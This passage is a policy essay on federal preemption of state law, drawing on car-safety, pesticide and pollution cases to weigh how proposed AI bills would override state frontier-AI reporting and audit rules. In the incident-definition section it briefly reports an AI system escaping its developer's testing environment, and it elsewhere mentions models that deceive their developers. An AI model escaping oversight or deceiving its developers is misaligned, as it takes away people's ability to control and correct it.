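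Even a much faster rollout would have prevented few of the 278,000 deaths. A fleet of 100,000 robotaxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover 5 billion miles, about 0.15 percent of American driving. At the average death rate, human drivers would cause about 60 deaths over that distance. If robotaxis prevented 85 percent of them, they would save about 50 lives a year, compared with roughly 40,000 road deaths. The benefit would grow with the fleet, and early experience makes later cars better, so a few years' delay could lead to many more deaths in the long run. But in 2018 no company had a driverless car ready to build in such numbers.

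The patchwork of state laws may matter more from now on, because companies that have solved the technical problem in one city will run into more legal differences as they expand. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) says the patchwork "could become the next major hurdle" to growth. Whether Congress can remove that hurdle depends on how far it is willing to move into road safety, which has been the states' responsibility. Frazier and Thierer concede that the 2017 bills dealt only with the design, construction and performance of vehicles and would have left states free to regulate road safety mostly as they already did. Even if both bills had passed, New York could have defended its hand-on-the-wheel law as a rule about driving, and the bridge to New Jersey might have stayed closed to robotaxis.

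## Lawsuits for harm where a federal standard exists

Arizona required no permit for Uber's test cars, but its courts could still have made the company pay for Elaine Herzberg's death, and Uber settled with her family within two weeks. Every state lets people sue over injuries from carelessness or defective products, whether or not a regulator has written a rule. Whether a federal standard is a floor or a ceiling does not by itself determine if such a suit can go ahead. Congress may bar stricter state rules and still let juries award damages, and courts have held that a federal statute barred suits even though its standards were only minimums.

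### How damages regulate

Suppose a factory under the same federal cap of 10 units emits 9, its neighbors fall ill, and a jury decides that a careful company would have kept to 6. Getting down to 6 would cost the factory $3 million a year. If the company expects to lose $5 million a year in verdicts, it will cut to 6, just as if the state had enacted that cap. If it expects to lose $1 million, it will pay and keep emitting 9. Verdicts therefore act like a stricter state standard, except that the company can pay damages instead of complying, and nobody knows in advance how much it will owe.

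The Supreme Court has not always treated damages as state regulation. Federal law bars states from regulating nuclear safety, but in 1984 the Court held that this did not rule out a $10 million punitive award to the estate of Karen Silkwood, a worker contaminated with plutonium. Congress had provided no federal remedy for people injured by radiation, and the majority doubted that it meant to leave them without any remedy.

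The Court reached the opposite result for medical devices in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a catheter that burst inside a patient. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the device, and the statute barred states from adding "requirements" of their own. The Court held that a jury's finding that the catheter should have been safer would count as such a requirement. It reasoned that a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients the device helped.

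### Two car accidents

The federal vehicle safety statute displaces differing state standards, but it also provides that meeting a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law," the judge-made law under which most injury suits proceed. The Supreme Court has reached opposite results in applying these two clauses to cars that met the federal standard.

| | *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) | *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) |
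|---|---|---|
| The accident | Alexis Geier hit a tree in a 1987 Honda with seat belts but no airbag | Thanh Williamson died in a 1993 Mazda minivan, in a rear seat with only a lap belt |
| The choice federal rules gave | Airbags, automatic belts or other automatic devices, in a rising share of new cars | A lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt in that seat |
| Why they gave it | To get a mix of devices, introduced gradually | Shoulder belts there seemed to cost too much for the benefit |
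| What the suit implied | Honda should have installed an airbag | Mazda should have installed a shoulder belt |
| Result | Barred, 5 to 4 | Allowed, with no dissent |

In *Geier* the Court first held that the clause on state standards did not cover lawsuits, because the liability clause assumes that some suits survive. It then held that the liability clause does not suspend the ordinary rule that state law gives way when it obstructs a federal purpose. Finally, it had to decide what the federal purpose was.

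The Department of Transportation at first required automatic protection in only 10 percent of 1987 models. It feared a public backlash if every car had airbags, and it wanted experience with several devices. A legal duty to put an airbag in every 1987 Honda would have defeated the mix of devices and the gradual schedule. The four dissenters objected that the agency had never written a preemption rule, so the majority was inferring one from the agency's explanations.

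The first two steps were the same in *Williamson*, but the department had a different reason for offering the choice. It had considered requiring shoulder belts in those seats and decided they were not worth the money. It was not seeking variety, and the government's lawyers told the Court that the suit did not conflict with the rule. Justice Stephen Breyer, who wrote both opinions, added that if a judgment about cost were enough to block a suit, nearly every federal safety standard would become a ceiling.

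Whether federal law preempts a suit depends on why the agency left companies a choice. If the agency wanted companies to choose a mix of options, a suit that punishes one of those options is preempted. If it merely saw too little reason to require more, the suit can go ahead.

Suppose a federal AI rule let developers test a model's hacking ability with either their own staff or outside experts. A hospital attacked with the model sues the developer, arguing that a careful developer would have used outside experts. If the agency had written that it wanted to compare the two methods, the developer could rely on *Geier*. If it had written that outside testing was too expensive to require, the hospital could rely on *Williamson*. A sentence in the agency's explanation that few people noticed at the time could decide the case years later, so companies have a reason to lobby over the explanation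 as well as the rule.

### Pesticide labels

The federal pesticide statute bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), Texas peanut farmers alleged that a Dow weedkiller had stunted their crops, although its label recommended it wherever peanuts grow. The Supreme Court held that a jury verdict about a label can count as a state requirement. But it allowed such claims if the state duty matched the federal ban on false or inadequate labels, because a matching duty is neither additional nor different.

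John Durnell relied on that reasoning. He had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, and a Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because Roundup's manufacturer, Monsanto, had not warned of cancer. On June 25, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the award by 7 votes to 2 in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*. The majority started from the fact that EPA approves each label and the company must then use it. EPA had repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, was unlikely to cause cancer, so it had approved a label with no cancer warning. The majority treated that approval as a federal requirement, so the warning Missouri required was an additional one.

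The majority distinguished *Bates* because it concerned whether a product worked, which EPA does not review when it registers a pesticide. Durnell also cited a provision under which registration is no defense to "any offense" under the federal act, but the Court held that it covers only EPA's own enforcement actions.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, one of the Court's conservatives. She argued that registering a pesticide does not create a binding labeling requirement, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. *US Supreme Court hands win to Monsanto*, from News From The States, reports that she also wrote that the majority had put national uniformity ahead of protecting consumers.

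Much depends on how well EPA keeps up with the science. The majority was satisfied because manufacturers must report new evidence of harm, anyone can petition EPA, and the agency must review each pesticide every 15 years. But the majority also noted that a federal appeals court had vacated EPA's 2020 decision on glyphosate. The FCC's experience with its 1996 radio limits suggests that an agency with a duty to reconsider may do little for years.

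Under the ruling, Missouri may still ban Roundup, because the statute lets states regulate the sale and use of pesticides, but neither its legislature nor its juries can require a cancer warning on the label. The majority pointed to similar labeling clauses in other federal statutes, including those on meat, cosmetics and nonprescription drugs, so the decision will probably apply well beyond pesticides.

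An AI statute could produce the same result if a federal agency approved each developer's warnings and states could not require different ones. A law that only required developers to publish truthful warnings, without an agency approving the text, would give companies a weaker argument.

### Pollution that crosses a border

When harm crosses a state line, a court also has to decide whose law applies. In *International Paper v. Ouellette* (1987), Vermont landowners sued over waste that a New York paper mill discharged into Lake Champlain. The mill had a permit under the Clean Water Act, which lets the state where a discharge occurs set stricter limits but gives neighboring states only a right to object. The Supreme Court held that the landowners could not use Vermont law, because that would let Vermont regulate a New York mill through jury verdicts. They could sue under New York law, even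 in a Vermont court.

This rule limits spillover but still allows lawsuits. The mill has to satisfy federal law and one state's law, however many states its waste reaches. Under a similar rule for AI, California law would govern a Texas hospital's suit against a California developer. The developer would face one state's liability law instead of fifty. But Texans would depend on a law they had no vote on, and developers might move to whichever state made it hardest to sue them.

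The rule fits greenhouse gases badly because they mix in the atmosphere, so no single state is the source of the harm. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Suncor and ExxonMobil in 2018, seeking money for the costs of floods, wildfires and other effects of climate change. They allege that the companies misled the public about the dangers of fossil fuels. Colorado's Supreme Court let the case proceed in May 2025, and the companies appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court, which heard *Suncor Energy v. Boulder County* on October 5, 2026.

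The companies mainly argue that interstate pollution has always been a federal subject, first under law that federal judges made and now under the Clean Air Act. If that argument fails, they argue that the act still restricts how state law can apply to emissions from other states, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Climate Change and State Authority*. Boulder replies that the act regulates emissions, not the sale or marketing of fuel (Bomboy 2026, *Climate change lawsuit to kick off Supreme Court's next term*).

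Boulder's distinction is a sound reading of the act, which says little about how oil companies advertise, but it describes the effect of damages less well. A large enough verdict would raise the cost of selling fuel everywhere, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh worried at oral argument that such suits could bankrupt the companies. But Chief Justice John Roberts said that state courts already hear many suits with nationwide effects, according to Whitehurst and Daly (2026), in *Supreme Court weighs local governments' climate change lawsuits*. Justice Elena Kagan compared the case to the suits against tobacco companies and opioid makers.

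The government's lawyer argued that states may not use their own law to fill a gap in federal law. Gorsuch asked whether EPA's withdrawal from greenhouse-gas regulation meant that "nobody can sue at all." The lawyer answered that Congress had addressed the subject in its renewable fuel standards. Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026) reports that a majority seemed doubtful of Boulder's case.

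The Court had not ruled by early December, and a decision is likely by June 2027. Justice Samuel Alito is not taking part, and a tie would leave the Colorado ruling in place. The justices could also decide that the case came to them too early, because no trial has taken place, and leave the preemption question open. More than two dozen similar suits depend on the answer, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026). Republicans in Congress introduced bills in September to shield fossil fuel companies from such suits.

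The states disagree. The Climate Litigation Database's *Suncor Energy (U.S.A.) Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County* lists one brief from 26 states and another from Tennessee supporting the companies, and one from 19 states supporting Boulder. The scholars Buzbee and Adler, who differ over federal minimums, both filed briefs supporting Boulder.

### What lawsuits reveal and what they cost

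Lawsuits can compensate injured people and also uncover facts that a regulator missed. Brooke Melton, a Georgia nurse, died in a General Motors car in 2010. Her parents sued, and an engineer working for their lawyer found that the company had changed the ignition switch in later cars without giving it a new part number. The old switch could slip, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. NHTSA had twice decided against a formal investigation. General Motors recalled about 2.6 million cars in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

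The Roundup suits uncovered internal documents suggesting that Monsanto employees had helped write an influential 2000 review of the herbicide's safety without credit. The journal retracted the review in 2025. A federal ceiling that ends lawsuits would also end this kind of discovery, unless federal investigators had the power to demand the same documents and used it.

The case against lawsuits is that juries given similar evidence reach very different results. Monsanto won many Roundup trials, but at least three juries awarded more than $2 billion. Judges later cut those awards or the company appealed them. Monsanto's lawyer, Paul Clement, told the Supreme Court that one Missouri jury should not second-guess EPA, according to KCUR (2026). The Atlantic Legal Foundation, which favors preemption, expects that if these suits are preempted, pesticide makers will spend on new products what they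 would have spent on litigation (*Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, 2026).

Bayer, which owns Monsanto, has already taken glyphosate out of the Roundup it sells to American households, citing the risk of lawsuits rather than safety. Verdicts in a few states changed the product nationwide, though no legislature had banned it. If EPA is right about glyphosate, gardeners lost a useful product with no benefit to their health.

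Vaccines are a stronger example of the danger. Suits over the whooping cough vaccine drove two of its three American makers out of the market in the 1980s, and the third estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales. Congress responded in 1986 by restricting suits against the makers and creating a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured children without proof of fault.

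W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) found that American manufacturers with low or moderate liability costs spent more on research and introduced more new products as those costs rose, while very high costs had the opposite effect. At the average level, liability raised the share of sales spent on product research by about 15 percent. The study compared companies, so other differences between them could explain part of the result.

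In 1994 Congress barred most suits under state law against the makers of small planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) found that the chance of an accident in those planes then fell by about 13.6 percent, apparently because owners who could no longer sue the maker took more care, for example by flying less at night and retiring old aircraft.

That study is good evidence that liability can make users careless, but pilots control much of their own risk. A hospital that suffers an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model, and it has much less power than a pilot to prevent the harm. Neither study compares differing state verdicts with a single national liability rule, so neither measures the effect of inconsistent verdicts.

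### What a statute has to say about liability

Small differences in wording have decided whether people could sue.

| Wording of the federal statute | How the Supreme Court read it |
|---|---|
| States may not add "requirements" (devices, pesticides) | Covers duties that juries enforce |
| States may not enforce a different "law or regulation" (boats) | Does not cover them, as the Court held in 2002 |
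| Meeting a federal standard does not exempt anyone from liability (cars) | Suits survive unless they obstruct a federal purpose |
| Registration is no defense to an offense under the act (pesticides) | Gives no protection to state suits |

If Congress wants to keep liability alongside a ceiling, the statute should say that it does not displace common-law duties, and that neither compliance with the federal standard nor an agency's approval bars a state suit. *Geier* shows that this may not be enough, so the statute should add that a state suit does not conflict with an agency's decision to leave companies a choice. If Congress wants to remove liability, it should name the claims it is ending and decide who will compensate the injured, as it did for vaccines.

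Two bills introduced in the current Congress in 2025 take opposite approaches. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue AI developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings, and would let states provide stronger protection. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from suits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how its model works and its limits. The protection would not cover recklessness or fraud.

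The House draft of June 2026 is less clear. It displaces state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Negligence law applies to everyone, so a family could probably still sue a developer for careless testing. But the draft would probably displace a state statute that made developers liable without proof of fault. The White House wants to stop states from penalizing developers when other people use their models to break the law. If Congress enacted the word "penalize" without defining it, courts would have to decide whether it covers compensation to a victim or only fines and punitive damages.

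## How the AI proposals divide authority, tested against these records

Every AI proposal before Congress has to settle what happens to state law, and the proposals do so differently. Suppose, for example, that a federal law gives frontier developers 7 days to report a serious safety incident. New York gives them 72 hours, and California normally gives them 15 days.

Suppose also that a state requires a yearly outside audit of every frontier developer with revenue above $500 million. One such company has revenue of $600 million and has spent $900 million on AI over the past three years. The FRONTIER Act, the main House bill, would require audits only of companies that spent at least $1 billion over that period, so the state's audit of this company would have no federal counterpart.

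### The June draft splits one duty in two

The House draft of June 2026 would stop states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." States could still regulate what happens after a developer releases the model to others.

Under this line, New York's reporting rule would apply to some incidents but not others. If a thief copies a model that the company has not yet released, the incident happens during development, so New York probably could not enforce its 72-hour deadline and the federal 7-day deadline would apply. If a released model carries out a cyberattack, New York's deadline would still apply. A model that a company uses only internally would count as unreleased, however powerful it is.

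A court might not divide the state laws so finely. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the wording could displace all three state frontier laws. On either reading, the wording would displace the state audit if the auditors examined how the company tested its model before release.

Some companies would also fall outside both federal and state rules. The draft counts a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeds $50 million, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, while the state laws use revenue only to identify large developers. A start-up that trained a huge model with investors' money but had revenue below the threshold could lose its state duties and gain no federal ones.

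Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but "net-negative as written" because it displaced so much state law. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). His group had already begun advertising against it in Trahan's home state.

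### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and narrowed its preemption, according to a Trahan release on Capitol Releases. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the revised bill on July 23, and the House sent it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

Under section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how they manage those risks, and incident reports. These areas are narrower than those in the June draft, but section 9 has no expiry date, while the June draft's ban on state laws would have ended after three years.

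The bill would override both state deadlines in the example and give every developer 7 days. The bill's actual deadline is 72 hours, the same as New York's, with 24 hours to alert law enforcement if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York would lose little at first, but it could never shorten the deadline.

The state audit would also end, and no federal audit would replace it. California law would no longer require the same company to publish a safety framework, and the company would be too small for the federal requirement to apply.

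The bar would also take effect before many of the federal duties. Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would apply from the day the bill became law. Large developers would then have a year to publish their first federal safety framework, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up the channel for incident reports. For up to a year, California could not enforce its requirement to publish a framework, and no federal one would be in effect.

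Section 9's bar on state incident-reporting rules protects more companies than the federal reporting duty covers. The bar applies to anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, and it covers reports to a state about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" of any size. Read literally, it would stop a state from requiring the makers of software that reads X-rays to report dangerous errors, though the federal duty to report falls only on frontier developers. A court might still uphold such a rule because the heading refers to "frontier AI."

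The word "new" is also open to dispute. If it means imposed after the federal act, California's duties would survive because the state imposed them in 2025. The sponsors intend the opposite. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the clause's targets. But the bill doesn't name them, and the Supreme Court now reads express preemption clauses by their ordinary wording.

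Section 9 might leave room for a much harsher state law, a ban on releasing any model that poses an unreasonable risk, because such a ban requires no disclosure, audit or report. New York's legislature passed a ban of roughly this kind in 2025, but the governor negotiated its removal. A state could not require developers to get approval before releasing a model, because the bill counts approvals as a kind of audit. Developers would argue that a ban obstructs the bill's procedure for letting the Commerce Department suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. They might win, but they would have to rely on implied preemption.

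States would keep a share of enforcement. A state attorney general who opts in would receive incident reports and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, though a federal suit over the same violation would pause the state's suit. This resembles the arrangement for food labels and avoids the exclusion of state enforcers that preceded the 2008 financial crisis.

Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The June draft had protected them, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the bill, calls that protection the draft's best-designed provision. Section 9 does not list whistleblowers among its subjects, so California could keep protecting them.

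The same analysis calls it "a bold bet" to displace state laws when the federal version might not survive in court. The federal duties are mostly compelled disclosures, so they are open to the same free speech challenge as the state laws. If a court struck them down and left section 9 in place, neither Washington nor the states could require anything on these subjects. Congress could prevent this by writing section 9 to lapse to the extent a court blocks the federal duties.

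### Proposals that leave stronger state laws standing

Trahan has since changed course. On November 19 she released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the bill text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the updated version would act as a floor, leaving stronger state laws in place, as would two rival proposals. The first, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require federal approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The second, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways.

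Under all three, New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would stand. California's 15-day deadline would be weaker than the federal 7-day one, but a company could obey both laws by reporting to the federal government on day 7 and to California on day 15. A court would therefore have little reason to strike down California's rule, and doing so would change little.

The state audit would probably stand as well, but it is less secure. The company could argue that Congress deliberately excluded smaller developers to spare them the cost, and that the state is interfering with that choice. A similar argument defeated Alexis Geier's suit over the missing airbag. Congress can answer it in advance by including a floor clause that says a federal decision not to impose a requirement does not prevent a state from imposing one.

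The MONITOR Act needs this protection most, because it relies on federal approval. A developer with an approved model could argue that a state cannot require more, as Monsanto argued about its approved label.

Floors also make slow federal rules less harmful. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer, and the state laws would stay in force in the meantime.

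Anthropic's proposal is harder to classify. In October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would override some state laws, but Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The rewritten text would determine whether New York's deadline survived.

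AI developers have tended to be more specific about preemption than about safety. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed one frontier developer's blueprint for federal law and found that it described preemption in far more detail than the methods for measuring risk.

| Proposal | New York's 72 hours | California's 15 days | State audit of the smaller developer |
|---|---|---|---|
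| House draft, June | Stands for released models only | Stands for released models only | Barred for three years if it covers work before release |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Anthropic's bill, October | Depends on the rewrite | Depends on the rewrite | Depends on the rewrite |
| FRONTIER Act, November | Stands | Adds nothing to the federal 7 days | Probably stands |
| SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts | Stands | Adds nothing to the federal 7 days | Probably stands |

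Broadband Breakfast reported that CCIA was still arguing for a single national rulebook at the end of November, when Congress was weighing a federal floor. For the industry, the last two rows of the table are the problem because they would let any state add another audit.

### Who decides that a state law is "more protective"

New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident is stricter than the FRONTIER Act's 7 days, but the two rules also define an incident differently. When Representative Erin Houchin announced the federal bill in July, she mentioned an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Even if such an escape hurt nobody, it would count as an incident under the bill because the developer lost control of the model.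 The Future of Privacy Forum describes the state definitions as requiring actual harm, such as death, injury or lost property, so by its account New York's rule would not cover the escape.

If a judge compares the rules as a whole, either could be more protective. If the judge compares them piece by piece, New York keeps its deadline but the federal definition replaces New York's, which produces a rule neither legislature passed.

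Congress can avoid comparing federal and state reporting rules by letting both apply, since a company can file twice. The state laws already reduce the duplication by accepting an equivalent or stricter federal report. Somebody has to compare the rules only when a company cannot obey both, or when a state rule adds one kind of safety but reduces another. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let developers stop auditors from copying or removing sensitive material. If a state required auditors to keep copies for five years, investigators could check the auditors' work, but the model would be easier to steal.

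Earlier statutes differ on who decides whether a state may regulate, and the results have been mixed. Under the "in the aggregate" test, EPA defers to California's view of its own vehicle standards, and the serious disputes have been about other issues. PHMSA decides whether a pipeline is interstate, and Sable Offshore asked the agency to reclassify its pipeline after California withheld approval. Courts are more independent, but they are slow, and judges know little about AI.

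An AI statute could combine these by letting the state make the first judgment and allowing a court to overturn it only if it was unreasonable. A federal agency has a better claim to the final decision on security, however, because a model stolen through a careless state audit could harm people everywhere. Congress would have to give the agency that power in the statute, since *Mozilla v. FCC* shows that an agency cannot assume it. Industry would object that the "unreasonable" test is easy for states to pass and that a company would have to obey the state rule while it sued.

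### What counts as "generally applicable"

Nearly all the proposals would leave general state law in place. The June draft exempts rules of "general applicability," according to DLA Piper. The FRONTIER Act as introduced preserves "generally applicable laws" that "do not target artificial intelligence developers." Four hypothetical state laws show where this becomes difficult.

| State law | Likely result under the FRONTIER Act as introduced |
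|---|---|
| Anyone who carelessly injures another person must pay | Stands |
| Product liability covers all software, including AI | Probably stands, because most of the companies it covers do not develop AI |
| Any company holding dangerous technology must report its theft within 72 hours | Probably stands, though AI developers would have to report to the state after all |
| Any company that spends over $1 billion a year training statistical models must publish a safety plan | Probably barred, because only AI developers fit the description |

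The last law never mentions AI and the second does, so a test based on wording alone would misclassify both. The White House does not use such a test. It describes child-protection laws, including those on AI-generated sexual abuse material, as generally applicable, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

The word "target" could also lead judges to ask about motive, as they did with the Iowa counties' pipeline setbacks. Challengers could then use a state legislator's speech about OpenAI to defeat a law that covers every software company. Congress could avoid this by defining a generally applicable law as one that imposes the same duty on a substantial number of companies that do not develop AI.

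Developers would answer that states could exploit that definition. A state could require every company with revenue above $500 million to publish how it prevents accidents that might kill more than 50 people. Chemical plants, airlines and AI developers would all have to comply, and the state would have recreated much of SB 53. But legislators would have to persuade the chemical plants and airlines, or pass the law over their opposition. That would limit the tactic, because a burdensome law is much easier to pass when only a handful of companies have to obey it.

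### Whether a developer can sell each state its own model

For much of the period after 1970, carmakers sold different versions of their cars in California and elsewhere. AI developers can vary their products by state more cheaply to comply with some rules, but can hardly do so at all for others. For example, a company that knows a user's location can show minors in Tennessee a more restricted chatbot by changing the filters around the model or the model's written instructions. This costs little, but it is imperfect because users can disguise their location.

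Changing the model itself for one state is expensive, because the company has to train and test another version and repeat the work at each update. If that cost $5 million each time and the company updated its model four times a year, ten state versions would cost $200 million a year. The company would probably build the strictest version for everyone, so one state would set the national rule, as California did when AT&T ended its zero-rating program nationwide.

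A separate state version would also do little against catastrophic risk, because an attacker could use the Nevada version against a Californian power grid. The car record therefore applies to rules on chatbots and hiring software, but not to rules on how dangerous a frontier model may be, for which the broadband record is the better guide.

The White House, which supports a ceiling, calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate at all. That argument is persuasive against state rules on training, but much less so against the California, New York and Illinois laws, which developers can obey without changing a model.

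### How fast the standards would age

The pipeline record is the most worrying here, because the rule on shut-off valves took 51 years. To avoid such delays, the FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to review its rules on safety frameworks every year, but the department would have to change only what it finds "necessary or appropriate." In 2012 Congress told the pipeline regulator to require valves within two years "if appropriate," and the rule came ten years later.

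The bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and the department could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing, the federal rules would not cover it until Congress changed the law. States might then be able to regulate it, except on incident reports, because the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from models above the threshold.

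Old pipe is replaced slowly, but AI models are replaced so quickly that a new rule would cover most of those in use within a year or two. That speed also makes a yearly review less impressive for AI than it would be for steel pipe.

The bill relies mainly on private verification to keep its safety rules from becoming outdated. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside organization, which would report on their safety at least every six months. The department could revoke a license if the organization's methods became obsolete. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, which supports the bill, argues in a statement on Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work," and that competing verifiers could keep up. If he is right, a federal ceiling would do less damage than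 it did for pipelines, because verification methods could improve without a new rule.

But the duty to hire a verifier would begin only a year after the department licensed one with capacity to take a client. An administration that disliked the idea could prevent the duty from taking effect by licensing nobody. Section 9 would still bar every state from requiring verification. States would then be in a position like that of cities under the FCC's 1996 radio limits, which stayed in force after a court found the agency's reasons inadequate.

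### Whether federal expertise exists

Federal agencies test the hacking ability of models in classified settings, which gives them knowledge no state can match. According to DLA Piper, the June draft would also have made the Commerce Department's AI testing center permanent by law, with a director overseeing evaluations of American and foreign systems.

Methods for assessing AI models are less advanced than the institutions. The FRONTIER Act would require the department to prepare a technical assessment before suspending a dangerous model, but only if it had "published methods bearing on the finding." The drafters evidently expected it might have none.

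This is closer to the early history of car emissions than to mature regulation. The first federal exhaust limits largely copied California's, and the FRONTIER Act also borrows heavily from the states, including California's computing threshold and its definition of a catastrophe. The June draft differed from the state laws in that it set a revenue minimum for all frontier developers, did not require that the harm come from a single incident, and left out models that deceive their developers. The July bill adopted the states' approach on all three.

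The pipeline record is a warning to both sides. Federal inspectors missed most of what was wrong at Olympic, and California's inspectors missed the weaknesses at PG&E. Being able to find problems did not help an agency that had too few people to look for them.

Castro and others who want a federal ceiling can reply that this is why the country should not spread its few AI specialists across several governments. Their argument is a good one for tests of whether a model can help build a weapon, because those tests require secret information, while emissions tests require only a laboratory. But a rule that developers publish their plans and report accidents takes far fewer specialists to enforce, and federal officials would also learn from the reports.

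### Whether the harm is local or national

The reasoning behind California's vehicle waiver does not apply to AI, because an AI catastrophe would not be unique to one state. Factory pollution is a closer comparison because it also crosses state lines, and Congress responded to it with a federal floor. AI's interstate nature is therefore an argument for federal law, but not by itself for a ceiling. The White House could fairly answer that a strict rule for Ohio's factories applies only in Ohio, while one state's strict rule for an AI model can change the product that everyone in the country uses.

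Much AI harm is local, such as a landlord's misuse of screening software or a chatbot that encourages a teenager's self-harm. For these harms, driverless-car law is a reasonable model, with federal rules for the vehicle and state rules for the road. The FRONTIER Act as introduced follows it in part. States could regulate the businesses that use AI, protect minors and decide what their own agencies buy. A state could even forbid training companion chatbots to form relationships with children, a restriction the June draft would have blocked.

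That leaves catastrophic risk, where both the benefits and the burdens of a state rule reach other states. The pipeline cases suggest distinguishing rules that can cut off other states' supply from rules that only burden the company. Michigan's order to close Line 5 would have cut off customers in other states and Canada, and a federal court blocked it before it took effect. A state that required its approval before a model's release could similarly delay the model for the whole country, so the part of section 9 that bars such approvals is the easiest to defend. Requiring a report within 72 hours is more like requiring a remote valve at a river crossing. It burdens the company, but people in other states still get the product.
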